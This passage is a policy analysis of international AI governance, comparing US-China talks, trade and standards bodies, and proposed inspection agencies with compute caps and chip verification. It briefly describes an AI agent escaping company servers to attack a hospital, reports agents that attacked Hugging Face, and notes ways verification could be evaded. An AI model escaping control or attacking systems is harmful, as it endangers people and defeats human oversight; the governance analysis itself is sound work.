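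These findings matter for any future treaty that relies on tests, because a ban on releasing models that score above a certain level would be unfair, or easy to evade, if countries measured the score differently. But the first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so they do not show that ten governments could jointly test a secret one.

Smaller groups of institutes have tested models before release. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The companies voluntarily gave access to these two allied governments. The network can share the methods developed in such tests, so that an institute in Nairobi or Seoul can use them on the models its country depends on.

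### The five questions

| Question | US-China dialogue | G7 and OECD framework | AI summits | *International AI Safety Report* | Institutes' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which leading states are inside? | Both | United States | Both have attended | Experts from both, but reportedly no US backing in 2026 | United States |
| What can it decide, and by what vote? | Whatever both accept | Voluntary codes, by consensus | Declarations that states may decline to sign | Its own findings | Shared test methods, by agreement |
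| How fast can it act? | Hours, if the channel works | Months | Once every 9 to 12 months or so | Yearly, with updates | Months for a joint exercise |
| Can it protect secrets? | Not yet known | Not needed, as companies publish their answers | No | It relies mainly on public evidence | Partly; pairs of allies share more |
| What follows a breach? | Loss of trust, or retaliation | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Not applicable | Exclusion from joint work |
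| Which functions suit it? | Incident notification; later, talks on limits | Technical standards, company reporting | Political attention, company commitments | Scientific assessment | Model evaluation, test standards |

The US-China dialogue is the only one of the five where limits on development could begin, because it includes the two states whose participation such limits most need. The two governments are far from agreeing to limits now, so a more realistic next step is to compare their tests for one shared danger, such as help with biological weapons, and then tell each other what they require of their own companies.

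### Signs that a dialogue has become an empty form

US and Chinese officials held their previous dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They described the talks as candid and constructive but never held a second round. Positive statements after a meeting and promises to meet again are therefore little evidence of progress.

The channel itself would provide better evidence. By mid-2027, each government should be able to name the office that answers messages and say that its staff have completed an unannounced test, even if the content remains secret. If the delegations still consist of trade officials and diplomats, with nobody who has investigated an AI incident, the talks have probably not reached the details a warning depends on.

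The next serious incident that crosses from one country to the other will test the US-China channel. The channel will have worked if the victim's government receives a warning before the press reports the attack, and uses it to limit the damage. If the message arrives only after the press report, the two sides should treat the delay as a failure and change the threshold or the reporting rules. If they only add the incident to the agenda of their next meeting, the dialogue will have become a formality.

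## Trade and standard-setting bodies compared with AI forums

The United States and China both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the two bodies that write many of the world's technical standards, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The G7, the institutes' network and the two AI treaties each include at most one of the two countries. Under WTO rules, a product regulation is harder to challenge if it is based on an international standard, so these bodies could help countries test frontier models the same way and accept each other's results. But they can't stop a developer from training or using a dangerous model, and the WTO has had no working appeals tribunal since 2019.

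### What shared membership is worth

The WTO has 166 members, which account for about 98% of world trade. The United States and China have already accepted its rules, so those rules could apply to AI products without either country ratifying anything. The WTO also has staff and committees that deal with regulations every week. Its committee on technical barriers to trade discussed 79 complaints and concerns about members' rules at its 100th meeting in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026).

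However, both countries joined the WTO to trade, not to restrain their AI companies, and either can block a new rule it dislikes because the WTO makes rules by consensus. Their membership is therefore most useful for work that existing rules already cover, such as common tests, and least useful for new restrictions.

### Rules on products

WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, the TBT Agreement, applies to mandatory product regulations and to the tests that governments use to check compliance. Three of its provisions matter most for frontier AI:

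- Under Article 2.2, a regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, taking into account the risk of not achieving it. National security and human health are both on the list of objectives, so a rule against models that help people build biological weapons would qualify.
- Under Article 2.4, governments must base their regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate.
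- Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues a listed objective and follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Another country can try to rebut the presumption.

A dispute over sardines shows how much force a voluntary standard can gain this way. The European Union allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines". Peru exported another species. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international food body, allowed sellers to call that species sardines if they added a word such as "Peruvian". In 2002 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that the EU should have based its regulation on that standard, although no country had been obliged to adopt it.

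The TBT Agreement counts a standard-setting body as international only if all WTO members can join. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the judges found that one agreement failed this test because countries could join only by invitation. The network of AI safety institutes, which has ten members, would probably fail too. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a recommendation that the institutes write standards themselves. They may be the best qualified to do so, but they would have to take their testing methods to an open body such as ISO before a government could rely on Article 2.5 of the TBT Agreement.

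### Models sold as a service

The TBT Agreement does not cover services, and most people use frontier models through a website or app while the model runs on the company's servers. A robot with a model inside it is a product. Downloaded weights are harder to classify, because WTO members have never settled whether digital downloads are goods or services.

The WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS)* has weaker rules on standards. When a WTO panel judges a country's licensing or technical requirements, it must take account of the international standards the country applies, but applying them creates no presumption in the country's favour. Every member must treat foreign countries equally and answer other members' questions about its rules. The duties to open a market and to treat foreign companies no worse than domestic ones apply only in sectors the country has listed. Many countries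 listed computer services in the 1990s, and a panel would have to decide whether those entries cover a chatbot.

Some WTO members have also agreed to base permits for services on objective and transparent criteria and to develop technical standards openly (WTO Plurilaterals, *Services Domestic Regulation*). A government that required a licence for frontier models could meet these conditions by publishing its tests and pass marks in advance, although publishing every test question would help companies cheat.

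Old trade commitments can unexpectedly apply to new technology. In 2005 the United States lost a case to Antigua and Barbuda because its commitment on recreational services covered online gambling. The judges accepted that American bans on remote gambling protected public morals, but the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to domestic companies that took bets on horse races. A country that tested foreign models but exempted its own would be open to the same objection.

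### The general and security exceptions

A country that breaks a trade rule may still have a defence. Article XX of GATT, the WTO's agreement on goods, allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, among other aims. These measures must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail, or serve as disguised protectionism. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* sets almost the same condition for services in Article XIV of GATS. The TBT Agreement has no separate exception, since Article 2.2 already requires a regulation's aim to be weighed against its effect on trade.

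GATT's security exception, Article XXI, lets a country withhold information and take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or come during a war or "other emergency in international relations". The article also lets a country carry out its UN obligations to maintain peace, so trade law would not prevent it from obeying a Security Council resolution on AI.

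The United States maintains that each country decides for itself when Article XXI applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed, and then accepted Russia's restrictions on the transit of Ukrainian goods. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' claim that its steel and aluminium tariffs responded to such an emergency.

A general fear that a foreign model is unsafe would probably not count as an emergency, as WTO panels have interpreted the term. A government that restricted the model would have a stronger case if it argued that the restriction protected human life. Export controls on AI chips are easier to defend on security grounds because armed forces can use the chips. China challenged the American controls at the WTO in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO could not judge questions of national security.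 The same arguments would arise if an AI treaty banned trade with non-parties.

### Disputes without a working appeal

When talks between two governments fail, a WTO panel can hear the dispute. The panel's report becomes binding when the members adopt it, which they do almost automatically unless one side appeals. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven. It has been unable to hear any since 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. A losing country can therefore prevent a report's adoption by appealing, and the winner then cannot get permission to retaliate.

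Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that countries have done this 25 times, including four in the past year. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that this was the 102nd attempt and that the United States again refused. The United States argues that the Appellate Body created obligations that members had never accepted, and has listed 56 examples.

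Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's head, nevertheless calls it a myth that the dispute system no longer works. Members have brought 55 new cases despite the paralysis, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), and many losing countries choose not to appeal. China, Brazil, the European Union and others have also agreed to let arbitrators hear appeals in disputes among themselves, so a dispute between China and the EU over a model test could end in a binding ruling. The United States has not joined this arrangement, so a ruling on an American model would bind only if the loser chose not to appeal.

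### The 2026 ministerial conference and the WTO's work on AI

World Trade Organization (WTO) ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026, but agreed on neither a joint declaration nor their main priorities (World Economic Forum, *MC14 in Yaoundé*, 2026). Since 1998, members had promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads. That promise expired because ministers could not agree on how long to extend it (Bloomberg Law, *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban*, 2026). Governments may now have more freedom to tax downloaded software, which could include model weights. Tariffs won't follow automatically, however (Hürriyet Daily News, *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals*, 2026). Members had still not resolved the matter when the WTO's General Council met in October (McLoone, *WTO General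 Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, 2026).

At the conference, 66 members decided to put a separate agreement on electronic commerce into force among themselves. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, considers this a step towards global rules on digital trade. The agreement permanently bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between participants. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the United States has questioned the agreement's legal status, while China has defended the interim arrangements. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the United States also objected that Okonjo-Iweala had no authority to act as the agreement's depositary, and the EU disagreed.

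WTO members that cannot agree on who may handle the paperwork for a digital trade agreement are unlikely to agree soon on binding AI rules. Disagreements over digital trade also held up other decisions in Yaoundé. Rashmi Jose of the IISD, a think tank, expects the range of digital issues at the WTO to keep growing, which would give members more opportunities to trade one issue for another but also more reasons to block agreements.

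The WTO's work on AI is mainly about trade. Its 2025 World Trade Report, which was devoted to AI, estimated that the technology could increase global trade by more than a third by 2040. The TBT Committee's November sessions covered 3D printing and data standards that work across systems. Regulators can use the committee to discuss incompatible AI rules, but it is not a place to assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

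### How ISO and IEC write a standard

ISO and IEC develop AI standards in a joint subcommittee, JTC 1/SC 42. Each country takes part through one national standards body. The American one, ANSI, is a private non-profit, while China's is a government agency. Experts from companies, universities and governments write the drafts in working groups.

A proposal first needs support from two thirds of the participating countries that vote, and several of them must promise to supply experts. The working group then writes a draft, which the subcommittee revises before the national bodies vote on it. Not counting abstentions, the draft passes this main vote if two thirds of the participating countries approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.

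Suppose 30 participating countries vote and none abstains. Twenty votes in favour would satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the draft would still fail because the ten votes against would exceed the limit of one quarter. At most seven countries can vote against a draft for it to pass, so it needs 23 votes in favour. Neither the United States nor China has a veto, but either could block a draft if seven other countries also voted against it.

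A standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. If work on a test for dangerous capabilities began in January 2027, governments could expect to use it in early 2030. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, the computing power of newly sold chips would be about sixteen times greater by then. A national standards body can save time by submitting a finished standard directly for the main vote. This fast track would suit a test that several institutes had already tried, but not an untested one.

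### The ITU and the European bodies

The ITU's members are states, though companies also take part in its technical work. Once a draft is ready, the ITU approves a technical standard in about two months on average, and sometimes in five weeks. Standards with implications for regulation take longer, because the ITU must consult governments and any of them may object. The ITU calls its standards "recommendations", and companies may ignore them unless national law or a contract makes them binding.

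In March 2025 the ITU adopted F.748.44, which its supporters describe as the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other systems. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, leads the effort to turn the standard into a working test system. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes ISO and IEC as more promising than the ITU for AI standards. That still seems right for a test that American laboratories would have to trust, though the ITU could be useful for technical details such as how to verify an AI agent's identity.

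The European bodies CEN and CENELEC write standards that support EU law. The European Commission requests a standard, experts draft it, and national members vote on it, with larger countries' votes counting for more. If the Commission accepts the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. American and Chinese companies can send experts through their European subsidiaries, but their governments have no vote.

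This system has been too slow for the AI Act. The Commission asked for the main standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed that deadline. Even after adopting exceptional measures to speed up the work, they aimed for the end of 2026. Partly because the standards were not ready, the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is August 2028.

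The delay affected frontier models less directly. The act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and a code of practice helps companies comply with them until standards exist. Regulators elsewhere could also start with a code or provisional test, so that a late standard doesn't hold up the law.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. A company that adopts it must write an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems on people, assign responsibilities, keep records, run internal audits and correct problems. It must also choose safeguards from a list and explain any it leaves out. An independent auditor can then certify the company, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025.

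The standard does not specify which dangerous capabilities a frontier developer should test for, what score is too high, or when to delay a release. One company might stop work on a model that could help design a virus, while another might release a similar model with a filter. Both could be certified if they followed their own risk procedures. Certification can still help a regulator, because a certified company will have written procedures and someone responsible for them, but it is weak evidence that any particular model is safe.

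### One evaluation rule from standard to trade law

Suppose Japan wants every developer to test whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon before releasing it in Japan. Ideally, SC 42 would publish a standard method first. The method might specify how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and how experts grade its answers. The institutes found in their joint exercises that such details can change the results. The questions would have to stay secret because they could be dangerous and because developers could train their models to pass.

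Japan could write its own test instead of waiting three years for the standard, because Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement applies only when a standard exists or is nearly complete. It would notify other members through the WTO, consider their comments, and normally leave about six months between publishing the rule and enforcing it. If a security or health problem were urgent, it could act first and hear comments afterwards.

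Once the standard existed, Japan could cite it in the regulation and benefit from the presumption in Article 2.5. That would protect Japan against the claim that the test was unnecessarily strict, but not against a complaint of discrimination. If Japan tested American and Chinese models but exempted comparable Japanese ones, then even with a good test it would probably breach Article 2.1.

The case would be harder if the standard let companies test their own models and Japan required independent testers. Japan would lose the presumption, but it could argue that self-testing was ineffective because developers have an interest in passing. After the sardines case, the complaining country would have to prove that the standard was effective and appropriate. Because a weak international standard would make a stronger national rule harder to defend, though not impossible, governments have a reason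 to send their own experts to SC 42 and not leave the drafting to companies.

The TBT Agreement could also reduce duplicate testing. Under Article 6, Japan should accept foreign test results whenever possible if it is satisfied that the foreign procedure is equivalent to its own. The American institute could test an American model once, and Japan could check the report. Article 5 requires Japan to keep a foreign company's information as confidential as a domestic company's. But if the model ran on servers in the United States and reached Japanese customers as a service, the weaker GATS rules would apply.

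If an American company objected, the US government could raise the matter in the TBT Committee and then bring a dispute. Either government could block the panel report by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. Japan and China both take part in the interim appeal arrangement, so a similar dispute over a Chinese model could end in a final ruling.

### Where the rule stops

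The developer could use the model internally without ever releasing it, perhaps running thousands of copies to write software or design the next model. The rule would then never apply, because nothing would enter the Japanese market. An agent could still escape from the company's servers and attack a Japanese hospital. Japan could require tests before internal use on its own territory, but WTO law would not oblige the United States to do the same.

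Military use would also fall outside both agreements. The TBT Agreement excludes specifications that governments set for their own purchases, and the main market-opening rules of GATS do not apply to services that governments buy for their own use. If the Pentagon ordered a version of the model without the usual safeguards, Japan could not use either agreement to demand a test.

Under the security exception in Article 10.8.3 of the TBT Agreement, a country can withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The United States could therefore confirm that a model had passed but refuse to explain how it had tested the model for dangerous biological knowledge. Japan could reject the result but could not make the United States reveal the evidence.

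Neither the WTO nor ISO has inspectors, so neither can send someone into a data centre in Texas or Guizhou to check the size of a training run. Private certification firms can visit companies that hire them, and national regulators can inspect facilities where their law applies.

Capping development is even further from what these rules do. SC 42 could write a standard for counting the computation in a training run, which treaty parties would need if they agreed to a cap. But the WTO's rules limit how much a country's regulations may restrict trade. They set no minimum level of safety, so a country that let its companies train models of any size would not break them.

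### The five questions compared

| Question | WTO | ISO and IEC | ITU | European bodies | Specialized AI forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which leading states are inside? | Both | Both, through national standards bodies | Both | Neither has a vote | Both in the US-China dialogue, only the United States in the institutes' network |
| What can it decide, and by what vote? | Trade rules by consensus; disputes through panels | Voluntary standards, by two thirds with no more than a quarter against | Voluntary recommendations, usually by consensus | Standards that can support EU law, by weighted vote | Mostly shared methods and declarations, by agreement |
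| How fast can it act? | Years for new rules | About three years, less on the fast track | About two months once a technical draft is ready | Years | Hours for a working warning channel, months for a joint test |
| Can it protect secrets? | Members may withhold security information | It publishes its standards; auditors can keep results confidential | It publishes its standards | It publishes its standards | Partly, in small groups of allies |
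| What follows a breach? | Retaliation, unless an appeal blocks it | Loss of a certificate, or legal penalties if a law requires the standard | Nothing, unless a law requires the standard | Loss of the presumption of compliance | Bad publicity or exclusion |

The specialized AI forums are better for evaluating a new model or warning of an incident, since they can work with secret information and don't need to publish a common text first. Once the institutes have found a reliable test, ISO and IEC are better placed to make it a standard that many countries can use. The WTO can then discourage governments from turning different tests into trade barriers.

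### Whether standards do more than treaties

Some officials and experts see standards as the most realistic way to govern AI. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standards bureau, told a UN summit in July 2026 that standards were the most practical entry point for cooperation. Stokel-Walker argues that governance happens in standards bodies when treaties are impossible. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, points out that following standards gives companies access to markets and finance.

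Standards can influence AI developers without a treaty or a vote in the US Senate. A bank may refuse to buy an uncertified system, an insurer may charge more to cover it, and a regulator may copy a standard into law. A company that sells worldwide may also build one product that meets the strictest common standard, even where the law doesn't require it.

The argument for standards is strongest when companies benefit from doing the same thing, as with file formats and common test procedures. It is much weaker when a standard would make a company give up a valuable model. A bank buying AI products has little reason to ask whether the seller's private research model could design a virus, and a company that never sells such a model does not need a certificate for it. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, acknowledged at the summit that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable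 in the current political climate and that the world will instead rely on "national frameworks applied globally". A standard cannot force a reluctant developer to do anything unless a national law backs it.

Standards can also favour the companies that write them. *Position* (2026), which argues for shared technical protocols alongside law, warns that standards can become trade barriers when established companies capture the process or smaller ones can't afford to comply. If large laboratories wrote the test for dangerous capabilities, they might design it so that their own models pass or so that only they can afford to run it. Governments could reduce this risk by paying independent experts to attend the working groups and by publishing a low-cost version of the test.

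## Proposals for a new agency with inspection powers

If the United States and China agreed to cap training runs, no existing forum could check whether they complied. Researchers have therefore proposed new bodies that could inspect data centres. Their usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A similar agency for AI could probably find the largest data centres now and count the chips in them. But it couldn't yet tell reliably what those chips were computing without visiting the site, and it could never recall a model that people had already copied.

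### Belfield's International AI Agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards for frontier AI, check compliance with them and help more countries share the benefits. The last task follows the IAEA's "dual mandate" to promote nuclear energy and guard against its military use. Without a share of the benefits, countries that have no frontier companies would have little reason to join.

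Governments would first regulate developers at home. A company planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations would have to notify its national regulator, assess the risks and let independent testers examine the model. The threshold would rise over time so that it covered only a few systems. The agency would then check that its members applied the same standards. Unlike a body that only certified jurisdictions, it could also inspect individual companies and data centres.

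Inspections come last in the plan's five phases. AI safety institutes would test new models, build up their network and agree on common standards through the AI summits. The agency would then begin monitoring, at first by comparing what companies had published with what they had promised. In the fifth phase, it would try out audits of data centres, where inspectors might open a few randomly chosen racks to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment. Belfield calls this a long-term goal, since the IAEA agreed on its model for inspections thirteen years after its founding.

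Two years later, the plan appears to have stalled in its third phase. The institutes have tested models together, but the summits have turned from safety standards to spreading the benefits of AI.

Belfield expects the first members to be the United States and its allies, probably without China. American chip controls, Western fears of Chinese espionage and general hostility between the United States and China are all obstacles to Chinese membership. A group of allies would be easier to bring together, but it could not verify a limit that China had also accepted. It would also depend on the United States, whose government rejects any global regulator. Belfield does not specify a voting rule, so it is unclear whether other members could order an inspection in Texas over American objections.

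### The conditional AI safety treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews rival proposals and recommends its own treaty, which would allow development above a threshold to continue only while AI safety institutes found the risks acceptable. The treaty would apply to civilian and military models, and it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

The proposed treaty gives no figure for the compute threshold, which the institutes would set and revise. The proposals in the review set thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The institutes could update the threshold without renegotiating the treaty, and one study in the review recommends updating it as often as every couple of months. But states would have to ratify the treaty without knowing which of their companies it would cover.

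The institutes would test models during development, with access to the models' inner workings, and accredited private auditors would check each company's security and management. If the institutes judged a risk unacceptable, the states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty does not specify what would happen if the American institute approved a model and the Chinese one did not.

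That disagreement is likely, because the institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. China would then have to accept an American institute's verdict on an American model, and the United States would have to accept a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese one. The tests also leave room for doubt, since Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. International inspectors could reduce suspicion between the two countries, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* says only that they "may be beneficial". Inspections would probably have to be compulsory between rivals.

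### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organization, and want to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so. They think this could take decades. Their draft treats training runs according to size:

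- Below 10^22 operations, developers need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they must report the run in advance and get approval.
- Above 10^24, the run is illegal.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10^23 is illegal.

The ban would start at a hundredth of the training computation that brings a model under California's SB 53. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that much. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can confidently predict, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. They call their numbers guesses that need further study.

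The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a facility declared to a new technical body. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Training runs in the middle range would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

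This would give each rival considerable assurance about the other, but other countries would have little say. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from both Washington and Beijing, unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work. The Council also approves challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating. If the consensus rule applied to these approvals, either Washington or Beijing could block an inspection of its own data centres.

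Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages. They also accept that the agreement would mean losing some benefits of AI and giving up the American lead. A government that considers a decades-long halt unjustified could still use the draft's registers and inspections to enforce a higher limit.

| | International AI Agency (Belfield) | Conditional treaty (*International Agreements on AI Safety*) | Superintelligence draft (Scher and colleagues) |
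|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 operations, rising over time | The institutes decide | Approval above 10^22, ban above 10^24 |
| Who inspects | National regulators, later the agency | Institutes and private auditors, perhaps an international body | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |
| Decision rule | None given | Institutes judge the risk; states enforce a pause | Consensus of the United States and China, each with a veto |
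| Who must join first | The United States and its allies | The United States and China | The United States and China |
| Protection of secrets | Remote checks that do not reveal the computation | Public institutes with security clearance run sensitive tests | Data stays at the site; special rules for sensitive facilities |

### How the threshold affects the search

A lower cap is harder to verify because a smaller cluster can exceed it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their maximum speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. The other times below scale up from that figure. The second column gives their view of how hard a cluster of each size would be to find.

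| Cluster, in H100s | Difficulty of finding it | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Challenging | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 1 day | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A cap of 10^26 operations could therefore rely mainly on watching large sites. But someone could exceed a cap of 10^24 in less than two weeks on a cluster that inspectors might never find. On Epoch AI's median estimate, 1% of the chips smuggled into China could together perform 10^24 operations in about two days.

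However, the higher cap would lose its value sooner. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues, then in a little over four years a run of 10^24 operations could match a run of 10^26 today. A treaty with the higher cap would have to lower it regularly, and would then have the same problem of finding small clusters.

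### What inspectors could check

Verification would start with each government declaring its data centres and the number, type and serial numbers of the chips in them. The agency would compare this list with the records of companies that make and sell chips. A few companies dominate the supply chain, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Belfield thinks a basic register could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Chinese manufacturers would have to report too if the treaty included China.

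Inspectors could check a random sample of registered chips instead of every one. If 1% of the chips on a large register were missing, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95), whatever the register's exact size. However, sampling would not detect chips that were never registered.

Governments could use satellites, thermal imaging and electricity records to find undeclared sites. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use. Power data can show that a site is busy, but it is weak evidence of whether the site is training a new model or answering users' questions.

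Inspectors at the site could learn more by installing tamper-proof cameras, measuring network traffic and checking how the chips are connected. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so a site with only slow connections could serve customers but not train a large model. This check would become less useful if developers learned to train over slower connections.

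The most direct evidence is a record of the training run. The operator would declare each large job and save copies of the model along the way. Inspectors could repeat part of the work from one copy and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the two did not match, the operator would have to explain what the chips had been doing. Repeating every job would take as much computing power as the original work, so inspectors would have to check a sample.

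Companies and armed forces would resist many of these checks. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids inspectors to remove data from a training site and allows less intrusive checks at sensitive facilities. Those lighter checks may be necessary to get armed forces to agree, but they would apply at the sites where a government could most easily hide a project.

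### Which methods are ready

*International Agreements on AI Safety* divides verification methods into four groups, from most to least feasible: customs and financial intelligence, remote sensing, inspections, and monitoring built into the hardware. The first two can begin without a treaty, because governments already collect this kind of information. Inspections need consent, trained staff and agreed rules of access, but other treaties show that they can work on a large scale. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons.

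Hardware monitoring would let an agency check chips remotely. For example, the agency could send a chip a coded signal and use the delay before its reply to calculate how far away it could be. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of the sender. Other mechanisms could report what a chip was doing or shut it down.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded in 2026 that none of this is reliable enough for governments to use yet. The most specific timetable dates from 2024, when the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published an estimate that mechanisms able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready in months. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and estimated that development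 would still take two to five more years.

On that timetable, the technology would be ready between late 2027 and late 2030. Governments would then have to deploy it. Scher and colleagues think adapting existing chips could take one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were, while replacing them with new ones might take about four. Full coverage might therefore come between late 2028 and late 2034. The later dates seem more realistic unless governments pay for the work, because the estimate had not shortened after a year.

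A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore have to rely on registers, intelligence and people in data centres. That could be enough to enforce a cap on the largest runs, but probably not a limit as low as 10^24.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspection is possible partly because bomb material is scarce and physical. The inputs and products of AI share these features to different degrees.

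| | Fissile material | AI chips | Algorithms | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to produce? | Yes | Yes | Often hard to discover, easy to repeat | Expensive to train, almost free to copy |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes | Yes | No | They cannot count every copy |
| Does theft leave something missing? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Is the dangerous amount stable? | Mostly | No, it falls as algorithms improve | Not applicable | One copy can be enough |

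Chips fit the comparison with nuclear technology best, and in one respect they may even be easier to control. Belfield points out that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each dual-use good covered by nuclear export rules, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies. But the IAEA can work with a nearly fixed quantity, about 8 kilograms of plutonium for a bomb, whereas the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling.

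Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a capable model, and inspectors cannot physically secure an idea. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven. They would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Officials would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organizations.

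Proponents of the ban consider it feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and any of them could have a useful idea. The ban would also heavily burden ordinary science, since officials would have to decide which improvements in machine learning were too general to allow. Without the ban, however, a fixed cap on computation becomes weaker every year.

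The comparison with nuclear material is weakest for model weights. An inventory will eventually show that plutonium has been stolen, but it won't show that a model has been copied, because the original is still in place. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models, so their draft restricts only large amounts of further training.

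They also expect that detecting the training of a new model will be much easier than detecting the dangerous use of an old one. In August 2025 they thought this gap was manageable because existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Models have improved since then. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had already learned how to hack, so an inspector looking for illegal training runs would not have stopped them.

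### Whether the IAEA can be copied

In a United Nations University working paper, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) argue that no existing institution can be "copy-pasted" to govern AI. They looked at the IAEA, the physics laboratory CERN, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IPCC, and thought an expert panel like the IPCC was the most promising first step. The UN has since created its Scientific Panel.

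Four main objections have been raised to copying the IAEA. Inspectors would have no agreed safety standard to enforce. Only a few dozen leading experts were evaluating models at the time. The IAEA's joint research projects take at least one to two years to produce results, by which time AI would have advanced. And the IAEA deals with states, while companies build frontier AI. The United States would probably also prefer its own regulators to international ones.

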